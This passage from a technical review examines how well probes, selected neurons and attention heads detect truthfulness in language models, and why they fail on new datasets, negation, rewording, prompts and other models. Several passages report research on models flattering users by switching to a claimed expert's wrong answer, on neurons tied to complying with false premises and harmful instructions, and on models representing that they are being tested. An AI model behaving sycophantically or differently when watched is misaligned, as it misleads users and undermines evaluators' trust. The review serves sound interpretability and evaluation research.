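*Readable but Not Controllable* found little overlap between the sets of selected neurons, even with about 21,000 examples per model. The top 50 neurons at two different token positions had between 0.4 and 3 neurons in common on average, depending on the model. The selection also changed with the measurement. One version measured only the gate's part of each activation, $f(w_{\text{gate},i}^\top h)$, and another measured the size of the neuron's whole contribution to the block's output. The probes were almost equally accurate, but their top 50 neurons had only one to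 four in common.

The overall pattern was much more stable. The paper compared the top 500 neurons at different positions using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of readings arrange the examples in a similar way. A value of 1 means the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale, and the four models scored between 0.86 and 0.95. A probe can therefore give reproducible results even when its list of neurons is not reproducible. Derogar Odolou and colleagues partly guarded against unstable lists by ranking neurons first by how many of three data splits they were selected in.

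### H-Neurons

The best-known case for a small, special set comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. They report that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether its answer is a hallucination. To find them, they sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. GPT-4o marked the tokens that stated the actual answer. For every neuron, they measured the share

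$$\frac{|k_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert_2}{\lVert m\rVert_2}$$

which compares the size of the neuron's contribution, $k_i v_i$, with the size of the block's whole output $m$. They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to separate answer tokens in wrong answers from everything else, and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of random neurons. The table shows the accuracy of both on TriviaQA and on questions about things that don't exist, where any confident answer is a hallucination. Guessing gives 50% on TriviaQA.

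| Model | TriviaQA: random | TriviaQA: H-Neurons | Invented things: random | Invented things: H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

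When two further datasets are included, H-Neurons beat random neurons in 23 of 24 comparisons, by 7 to 38 points. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where H-Neurons did worse.

These results conflict less with the 2026 studies than they appear to. The reported shares imply about 160 H-Neurons in Mistral-7B and only about nine in Llama-3.1-8B. NeuroActiSep and the medical study also found that selection helps most in very small sets. Gao and colleagues show that a few well-chosen neurons predict much better than a few random ones, but a few hundred random neurons might still do as well. If their random neurons were drawn from all layers instead of being matched to the layers of the chosen ones, that may also explain some of the gap.

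It is less clear what the neurons predict. Each training question had either only right answers or only wrong ones, so the neurons may respond to the model not knowing an answer rather than to the answer being wrong. Gekhman and colleagues designed their training data to avoid this problem. The neurons' success on invented things is consistent with both explanations, and comparing them with random neurons can't show which is correct.

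### What happens when researchers change the neurons

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, gave in when a user disputed a correct answer, or obeyed a harmful instruction. All four rates tended to increase with the factor. On average, they rose by about 3 percentage points per unit of the factor for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. The rates didn't always rise steadily. Gemma-3-4B, for instance, gave in to users more often at first and then less often as the factor increased.

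Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons encode a general tendency to comply, which also leads the model to answer questions it should decline. If so, the neurons predict false answers and affect behaviour but aren't specific to truth. The size of their effect is hard to judge by comparing only with the unmodified model, because tripling the activations of arbitrary neurons can also disturb a model. Scaling random neurons with similar-sized contributions by the same factors would show how much of the change is specific to H-Neurons.

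Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, selected neurons by their influence on the answer instead of their ability to predict it. Their prompt gives a TruthfulQA question with one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order. They used integrated gradients, a method that moves a neuron's activation gradually from a baseline $k_i^0$ to its actual value $k_i$ and adds up the effect on the probability $p$ of choosing a given answer:

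$$\text{Attr}_i = (k_i - k_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial p}{\partial k_i}\Big(k_i^0 + \alpha(k_i-k_i^0)\Big)\,d\alpha.$$

A candidate truth neuron has a higher value for the true answer than for the false one and is among the most influential neurons on at least 40% of the questions. Li and colleagues chose candidates on half of the questions and tested the difference statistically on the other half, so they didn't confirm a neuron on the same data they used to pick it. They included units from the attention blocks as well as MLP neurons.

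They then set the activations of the truth neurons to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Truth neurons | Accuracy, unmodified | Random neurons silenced | Truth neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 49.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% |
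| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 49.4% |

Silencing truth neurons lowered accuracy on every model, while silencing random neurons barely changed it. This is good evidence that the selected neurons affect the answers. The size of the drops is less certain, because Li and colleagues tuned one selection threshold by hand for each model, partly based on the effect of silencing the neurons. The OLMo-2-7B result is also weak evidence, because the model's accuracy before silencing was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

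The evidence that these neurons are specific to truth is weaker. Li and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so the true answer was always the one the model chose. A neuron that supports whichever option the model has chosen would therefore pass their selection. Silencing such neurons would push accuracy towards 50%, which is where four of the six models ended up. Accuracy also fell on TriviaQA and MMLU, a set of exam questions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of a general truth mechanism, but they posed both as choices between options, so damage to the model's ability to choose would lower those scores too.

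Questions that the model gets wrong could distinguish between the two explanations. On these questions, a neuron that promotes truth should still favour the true answer, while one that supports the model's choice should favour the false answer.

*Readable but Not Controllable* tested whether neurons that predict wrong answers also help cause them, and found no clear effect. Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so the selected neurons may have a small additional effect. Stronger changes didn't reliably make the answers more or less correct. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls after correction for multiple tests. However, several had fewer than 50 wrong answers in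 the test data, too few to detect a modest effect. The experiments changed only one layer at a time, and changing several layers at once might work better.

Adding or removing a whole direction may have more effect than changing separate neurons. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues found that strengthening the average difference between hallucinated and factual responses made the model less truthful, and removing it made the model more truthful. They used ten random directions as controls. However, the medical study also tested a difference-of-means direction without reliable success, so this result from one model and one dataset may not generalize.

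The way each study chose its neurons may explain why Li and colleagues' results differ from the medical study's. Integrated gradients identify neurons that change the output, so silencing them should have an effect. Ranking by AUROC identifies neurons whose activations differ between right and wrong answers, and many of those may only reflect a process elsewhere in the model. Lee and colleagues make the same point about H-Neurons, that a small group of neurons could drive hallucination while many others only reflect it. NoVo and TruthV select heads and neurons by how well they predict, so their accuracy gives little reason to expect that changing those components would make a model more truthful.

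## When a selection fails on new questions, wordings and models

Components that predict truthfulness well on one kind of question can do much worse on another. Ho et al. and Liu et al. both measured this drop by choosing components on the full training set of one dataset and testing them on the others. NoVo's best-known result, on TruthfulQA, relies on this kind of transfer, since its voters were chosen using ARC-Easy.

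### Choosing on one dataset and testing on another

The first table shows results for NoVo with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The 30-question column averages results over 200 random draws from the dataset being tested, and the last two columns use the full training set of another dataset.

| Tested on | Own training set | 30 own questions | Best other source | Worst other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.11% | 62.78% | 64.63% (SWAG) | 41.86% (CommonsenseQA 2.0) |
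| SWAG | 74.19% | 70.49% | 72.83% (HellaSwag) | 54.55% (CommonsenseQA 2.0) |
| QASC | 67.60% | 66.70% | 60.15% (Social IQA) | 49.14% (CICERO v2) |
| CosmosQA | 68.94% | 67.64% | 66.83% (QASC) | 53.70% (ARC-Easy) |
| CICERO v1 | 51.48% | 46.81% | 43.89% (CICERO v2) | 37.96% (ARC-Easy) |
| CICERO v2 | 75.73% | 74.41% | 72.24% (Social IQA) | 63.65% (HellaSwag) |
| PIQA | 79.22% | 76.15% | 76.50% (HellaSwag) | 67.46% (CommonsenseQA 2.0) |
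| Social IQA | 70.21% | 70.34% | 70.98% (ARC-Easy) | 65.15% (HellaSwag) |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 61.67% | 61.75% | 60.80% (QASC) | 59.74% (Social IQA) |

On HellaSwag, heads chosen on its own training set score 70.11%. Heads from SWAG, which also asks how a passage continues, still score 64.63%, but heads from the yes-or-no questions of CommonsenseQA 2.0 score only 41.86%. Because the guessing rate $g$ differs between datasets, it helps to calculate the share of the lead over guessing that survives the transfer:

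$$R = \frac{a_{\text{transferred}} - g}{a_{\text{own}} - g}$$

where each $a$ is an accuracy. With $g = 25\%$, the SWAG heads keep 88% of the lead on HellaSwag and the CommonsenseQA 2.0 heads keep 37%.

The second table is for TruthV's argmax version with Gemma-2-2B. It uses a single draw of 30 questions.

| Tested on | Own training set | 30 own questions | Best other source | Worst other source |
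|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO v2 | 79.54% | 77.87% | 73.95% (CICERO v1) | 57.77% (CommonsenseQA 2.0) |
| CICERO v1 | 65.14% | 60.78% | 61.72% (CICERO v2) | 42.82% (CommonsenseQA 2.0) |
| QASC | 74.73% | 73.97% | 73.43% (CosmosQA) | 55.29% (CICERO v2) |
| CosmosQA | 72.50% | 71.66% | 68.51% (QASC) | 61.57% (CICERO v2) |
| HellaSwag | 73.84% | 69.85% | 72.29% (SWAG) | 63.56% (CICERO v2) |
| SWAG | 74.61% | 73.40% | 73.83% (CICERO v1) | 64.94% (CICERO v2) |
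| Social IQA | 71.14% | 69.86% | 70.98% (CosmosQA) | 67.81% (CommonsenseQA 2.0) |
| PIQA | 81.01% | 79.92% | 81.45% (CosmosQA) | 75.46% (CommonsenseQA 2.0) |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 59.35% | 56.55% | 58.91% (HellaSwag) | 56.55% (CICERO v2) |

All the transferred selections beat guessing, so they rely partly on something these datasets share. Selecting on another dataset loses about 9 points on average for NoVo's heads and 6 for TruthV's neurons. The two tables use different models, so this difference doesn't show that neurons transfer better than heads.

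Liu and colleagues conclude that 30 questions from the target dataset usually beat a full training set from another dataset, as they do in 48 of 72 comparisons. The 30 questions beat every other source on CICERO v2, where they give 77.87%, and on QASC and CosmosQA. But six of the eight other sources do better on PIQA, and four do better on HellaSwag. For NoVo, the 30 questions beat every other source on five of the nine datasets. So a few target questions are usually a better choice than thousands from an arbitrary dataset, but thousands from a closely related dataset can work better.

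A transferred selection can beat guessing and still be useless if the model's own output probabilities do better. When its heads are chosen on the dataset being tested, NoVo scores below the log-likelihood baseline on two of the nine datasets, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA 2.0. With heads chosen on a different dataset, it scores below the baseline in 36 of 81 cases. On SWAG, the baseline scores 63.31%, higher than six of the nine head sets chosen on other datasets.

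### Format, topic and type of reasoning

Components seem to transfer better between datasets that share a format. For NoVo, SWAG and HellaSwag are each other's best source of components. For TruthV, the same is true of the two CICERO datasets, which both ask for inferences about a dialogue. CommonsenseQA 2.0 has the most unusual format, because its candidate answers are just "yes" and "no". Components selected on it have the largest average loss in both tables, 11 to 13 points on the other datasets.

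Sharing a topic matters less. ARC-Easy and QASC both contain science questions, but heads chosen on ARC-Easy rank seventh of nine sources on QASC, with 55.94%. Heads chosen on Social IQA, which is about people's motives and reactions, do better than ARC-Easy's heads on QASC and better than QASC's heads on ARC-Easy.

The type of reasoning may matter too. Social IQA and CICERO v2 both involve working out why people act as they do, and Social IQA is the best source for CICERO v2 in NoVo and the second best in TruthV. But similar reasoning can't explain every result. QASC is the best source for CosmosQA in both tables, although QASC consists of short science questions and CosmosQA is about causes and effects in everyday stories.

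Selections often transfer better between two datasets in one direction than in the other. TruthV neurons selected on CosmosQA score 81.45% on PIQA, slightly above neurons selected on PIQA itself, while the PIQA neurons lose 8.5 points on CosmosQA. Knowing that two datasets are similar is therefore not enough, and anyone reusing a selection has to test it in the direction they need.

Ho and colleagues note that accuracy on CommonsenseQA 2.0 hardly depends on which dataset was used to select the heads, with a standard deviation of 0.59 points. They conclude that performance on unfamiliar data depends mainly on the dataset being tested. This stability is less impressive because even heads selected on CommonsenseQA 2.0 itself score only 12 points above guessing, so accuracy has little room to fall.

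These datasets differ in format, topic, length and reasoning, so the tables don't show which difference explains the results. The experiments below change fewer things at a time. Most of them use trained probes, and nearly all the rest use difference-of-means directions, so their results only suggest how voting heads and neurons would behave.

### Negation

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a logistic-regression probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. But on negated statements, the AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so those probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones.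 Probes in the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement.

An AUROC near 0 means that the probe's scores separate true statements from false ones but rank them in the wrong order. A probe that detects familiar pairs, such as "Paris" and "France", would do this on negated statements, because a familiar pair makes the affirmative statement true and the negated one false.

We can write such a reading as

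$$r = (a + b\,p)\,t$$

where $t$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part $a$ responds to truth itself, while $b$ responds to truth in a way that reverses under negation. The gap between true and false is $2(a+b)$ for affirmative statements and $2(a-b)$ for negated ones, so the reading inverts whenever $b$ is larger than $a$.

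Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lay along two directions, a general one and one that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. Earlier work had reported that representing truth requires two dimensions, one of each type, but it had analysed only layer 12, which Poulis and colleagues argue is a transitional stage.

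A voting method would be vulnerable in the same way because it uses the support set to fix each component's direction. Given the question "Which of these is not a mammal?", heads that respond to familiar associations would vote for a mammal. If many heads did this, accuracy could fall below chance.

The location of the voters offers some protection. TruthV's best neurons are in the middle and final layers, and Ho and colleagues found both of NoVo's voter types spread evenly through Llama-2-7B after the ninth layer. But this may not be enough, since Bao and colleagues' probes on the same model failed to beat chance on negated statements for any of their six topics.

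The failure comes from the choice of direction, not from missing information. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on negated statements, and probes performed as well on these as on the original statements. Adding negated examples to the labelled set, as Marks and Tegmark did, is therefore a promising remedy.

### Questions that take several steps

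Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Their probes for simple city facts transferred well to statements that joined two such facts, but poorly to statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Training on a version with only two cities didn't help. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city version. The model's activations therefore contained a usable signal that the two-city probe didn't use.

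The arithmetic results are different. A probe trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three. But with one prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59. In that case the last token held little signal for any linear probe to find, so choosing a new direction would hardly help.

Harder statements in these tests are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the effect. The best layer also changed, with probes for simple facts working from the early or middle layers on and those for arithmetic and counting needing later ones. A support set of simple factual questions might therefore select components from layers too early for problems requiring calculation.

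### Typos, word order and translation

Haller and colleagues tested whether small changes in wording affect the model's representation of truth. They altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering clauses in the style of Yoda from Star Wars, or translating them into French and Spanish. For each altered set, they trained new probes on labelled examples and tested them on statements altered in the same way. A transfer test would instead apply probes to a kind of text they were not trained on.

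On the original statements that Azaria and Mitchell had collected, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the changes made the text less probable under the model. Translation lowered it more than the other changes did, even though it didn't make the text measurably less probable. The probes still degraded when Haller and colleagues kept only exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the drop.

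Some of the loss may come from damage to the text itself, since a typo can turn one name into another and machine translation can introduce errors. The comparison between models is also hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues summarise each model by the slope of AUROC against perplexity, and Llama-3.1-70B has the steepest decline with the larger of their trained probes, a small neural network. But a slope can also be flat because the probe never worked. They therefore excluded the 1-billion-parameter Llama, whose AUROC was only 0.59 before any changes. The linear probes on the two Gemma-3 models have slopes of almost exactly zero on most datasets, possibly for the same reason.

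If even new probes do worse on altered text, new labels can recover only part of the lost accuracy. Ho and colleagues tested voting heads directly by inserting random characters and punctuation into TruthfulQA texts without choosing new heads. Accuracy fell towards guessing as the number of insertions grew. The heads that attend mainly to full stops and other final tokens deteriorated sooner than those that attend to associations between words. This agrees with their finding that removing just the final full stop lowers accuracy on TruthfulQA by 25 points.

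### The prompt around the examples

The direction a probe learns can change with the surrounding prompt, even when the statements stay the same. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements presented with the question "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular in many layers. When the probes trained on bare statements were applied to the question format, AUROC dropped sharply in some layers.

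The instruction's exact wording mattered less than whether the prompt called for a judgement. Differently worded instructions gave closely aligned directions. Replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little, but leaving out "Answer:" brought the direction back close to the one for bare statements. The model seems to represent a statement differently when the next token has to be a judgement of it.

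An instruction can also improve transfer. Adding one raised the average AUROC of a probe trained on one-operation equations from 0.96 to 1.0 on the simpler factual statements. For two-operation equations, transfer was weak without an instruction, but the average rose to 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly in transfer from counting tasks to simple facts.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured the effect on difference-of-means directions, which involve no training. The directions were for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's activations reflect that it is being tested. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. The experiment covered ten models with up to 7 billion parameters.

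| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Same pair of framings, different tasks | 0.9995 |
| Different pairs of framings, same concept | 0.3749 |

A cosine of 0.3749 corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27% of the variance among the directions was common to all the framings, and most of the rest was specific to a single framing.

The effect is probably smaller for truth directions. In Noël's design, the two classes differ in their framing, so the wording of that framing directly affects the difference between their averages. In a truth probe, the same instruction usually surrounds both the true and the false examples, so anything it adds equally to both cancels out. Noël didn't measure truth directions, but Poulis and colleagues' results show that the cancellation is incomplete, at least for trained probes.

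The figure of 0.9995 is a reason for caution about checks that split the labelled data in half. Such a check measures sampling noise, and two halves that share a prompt can agree almost perfectly on a direction that another prompt would change. Noël estimates that more framings would make the scores much more reliable, while more test items would hardly help. Someone building a probe with 30 labelled questions could likewise spread them over several instructions, although this would need testing for voting heads and neurons.

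### The kind of falsehood

A statement can be false in different ways, and a model can have different reasons for producing it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained logistic-regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (what follows from given premises)
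- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether a described action is generally considered right)

A probe trained on any one of these five datasets worked well on the other four. The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two further datasets, although probes trained directly on those two scored above 0.95.

The first dataset concerns sycophancy. The model answers a science or maths question, then answers it again after a user who claims expertise says they prefer a different option. If the model switches to the user's option, the second answer counts as a lie. In the second dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. This reverses the labels, so true statements violate the user's expectation and count as lies.

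Neither dataset tests quite the same thing as a factual benchmark. A switch after an expert's comment may be flattery or a reasonable response to new evidence. With the reversed labels, a probe that tracked only factual truth should have an AUROC near 0, so a value of 0.55 suggests that the role-play instruction also disturbed the factual signal.

Training after the initial text prediction stage seems to increase the separation. Probes for the factual kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but their evidence shows only that the two changes occur together.

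The support sets for NoVo and TruthV contain questions with no social pressure. The components chosen with them may work well on such questions but fail to detect when the model gives an answer to please someone.

### Why directions from different datasets can disagree

The results so far can be put in geometric terms. Suppose a new dataset has a mean difference $\delta$ between true and false examples, and covariance $\Sigma$ within each class. If the classes are normally distributed, a direction $w$ from an older dataset has an AUROC of

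$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top \delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

on the new one, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best possible direction for the new dataset is $w^* = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Substituting $\delta = \Sigma w^*$ gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{C\,D}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad C = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w^*}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\,\sqrt{w^{*\top} \Sigma\, w^*}}$$

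where $D = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$ measures how well the best direction separates the classes, and $C$ is a cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. With $D = 3$, the best direction has an AUROC of 0.98. A transferred direction with $C = 0.5$ has 0.86, one with $C = 0.1$ has 0.58, and one with $C = -0.5$ has 0.14, which is the inversion seen with negation.

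Ying and colleagues call this kind of cosine the Mahalanobis cosine, and compute it with the covariance of the whole test set. Across their pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine is misleading because it counts thousands of entries that barely vary. Suppose two probes have weight vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and the first entry has a variance of 100 while the others have 0.01. The ordinary cosine is 0.1, which suggests the probes are almost unrelated, but they rank new examples almost identically and their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.999.

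This explains a transfer failure but can't predict one without labels, because computing $w^*$ requires labelled examples from the new dataset.

For plain mean differences, however, the ordinary cosine matters directly. If $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the mean differences in the old and new datasets, projecting the new data onto $\delta_A$ separates the class averages in proportion to $\delta_A^\top\delta_B$. When the two directions are perpendicular, true and false examples have the same average score, and the AUROC will normally be about 0.5.

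Lee and colleagues report that the mean differences for TruthfulQA, HaluEval's dialogues and FaithDial were orthogonal to one another, even though each separated true from false responses within its own dataset. They compared directions within and between datasets, and suggest that the result reflects different geometries for different types of hallucination, not just how each dataset was made. These explanations are hard to separate with three datasets, because each type of hallucination comes with its own style of text.

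They also point out that a detector that combines several directions may transfer even if the separate mean differences are orthogonal. A covariance correction could have a similar effect, because $\Sigma^{-1}\delta_A$ may have a component along $\delta_B$ even when $\delta_A$ does not.

### Evidence for shared truth directions

The failures above don't rule out a general signal for truth. In Ying and colleagues' study, probes transferred among all five kinds of truth, though these have little in common on the surface. Transfer from one-operation arithmetic to city facts is even harder to explain by shared vocabulary. Bao and colleagues' probe, trained on simple statements, helped to filter a model's own answers to general-knowledge questions. Poulis and colleagues summarise Bao and colleagues' study as finding strong transfer across logical variations of a statement and weaker transfer to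 question answering.

More varied training data also helps. Liu, Chen and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe averaged 54% on other datasets, but in the same 2024 study they found that probes generalised better after training on more than 40 datasets. Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their datasets, including the sycophantic and role-play ones, and it did about as well on each as a probe trained only on that dataset.

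Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general truth directions exist and that narrow training fails to find them. A simpler possibility is that one probe succeeds across datasets by adding up unrelated directions. If two datasets have perpendicular mean differences $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the sum $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ separates the class averages in both, because each part adds nothing to the gap between the other dataset's averages.

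Their further evidence makes this less likely. When they removed the joint probe's direction and trained again, they found several mutually perpendicular directions that each worked across the datasets. Sums of unrelated directions could produce this result only if each dataset had several directions of its own. After they removed four general directions, probes trained on one dataset stayed accurate on it but fell towards chance on the others. The activations thus seem to contain both general and narrow truth signals, and a probe built from one dataset will usually mix them.

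The two cross-dataset tables are consistent with this pattern for selection without training. Every transferred set of heads or neurons kept at least a third of its lead over guessing, but nearly all did worse than components chosen on the target dataset. Choosing components on a mixture of formats should favour those that work across formats, since a component that works on only one would score poorly overall. The gain with trained probes makes this worth trying.

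### Moving to another model

A list of selected components refers to positions in one network. Head 12 of layer 20 in Mistral-7B has no counterpart in Qwen3-4B, which began from different random weights. Even a neuron with a similar role may need the opposite voting direction, because the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. Ho et al. and Liu et al. therefore chose components separately for each model.

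A selection is more likely to transfer between models that share a base. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B were both trained from Llama-2-7B's weights, so their heads and neurons still correspond one to one, and many may have kept their roles. But Ying and colleagues' sycophancy results show that further training can also change how truth signals relate to each other. Selecting the heads again takes seconds once the labelled questions exist, so there is little reason to reuse an old list without testing it.

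Settings may also fail to carry over to another model. Lee and colleagues detected hallucinations best at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 in Mistral-7B and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy differed little between neighbouring layers, so using another model's best layer matters less than choosing the wrong components.

Comparing models by their probe scores is riskier, because the result of a comparison based on one prompt may depend more on the prompt than on the models. In Noël's experiment on four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between evaluation-awareness score and model size was 0.94 with one pair of framings and −0.82 with another. Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores was due to the model alone.

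### A check before relying on a selection

Anyone planning to use selected components on new material can first test them on a few held-out sets. Most of these sets can reuse the same labelled questions, because changing the wording or the model doesn't change the correct answers.

| Held-out set | New labels needed |
|---|---|
| Fresh questions from the support set's source | yes |
| Questions in the format of the intended use | yes |
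| Negated questions | no, but the right answer changes |
| The first set with two or three other instructions | no |
| The first set with typos, or without final full stops | no |
| The first set with a user who suggests a wrong answer | no |
| Questions that require calculation or several facts | yes |

On each set, measure the accuracy of the existing components, the accuracy of components chosen again on part of that set, and the log-likelihood baseline. The comparison between the first two is the most useful, because it shows whether new labels would help:

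| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Old components below guessing | their directions have reversed | add examples of this kind to the support set |
| Old components poor, new ones good | the selection is too narrow | choose again, or use a more varied support set |
| Both poor | the readings carry little information about truth here | use another method |
| Old components no better than log-likelihood | the probe adds nothing | use log-likelihood |

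A drop of 10 points or more against newly chosen components is a reasonable sign of failure. It is larger than the drop from choosing with only 30 questions in NoVo's tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct and TruthV's on Gemma-2-2B. If there are only two options, or if the components were never far above guessing, the retained share $R$ is more informative, and a value below about 0.8 deserves attention. These cutoffs are rules of thumb, and uses where errors have serious consequences would need stricter ones.

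Each set should have about 200 test questions, because a 10-point drop is hard to tell from chance with only 30.

When a change in wording doesn't affect the right answer, researchers can also check the probe without labels by running it on the same questions in both wordings and counting how often its answer changes. Whenever it does, at least one of the two answers is wrong, so the average error rate over the two wordings is at least half the share of changed answers. For example, if 30% of the answers change when only the instruction is reworded, the probe is wrong at least 15% of the time on average. A low rate of change doesn't prove that the probe is accurate, since it could be making the same mistakes in both wordings.

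When a difference-of-means direction judges single answers, these comparisons should use AUROC instead of accuracy. The threshold needs a separate test on each set, because the best threshold can change even when the direction still ranks answers well.
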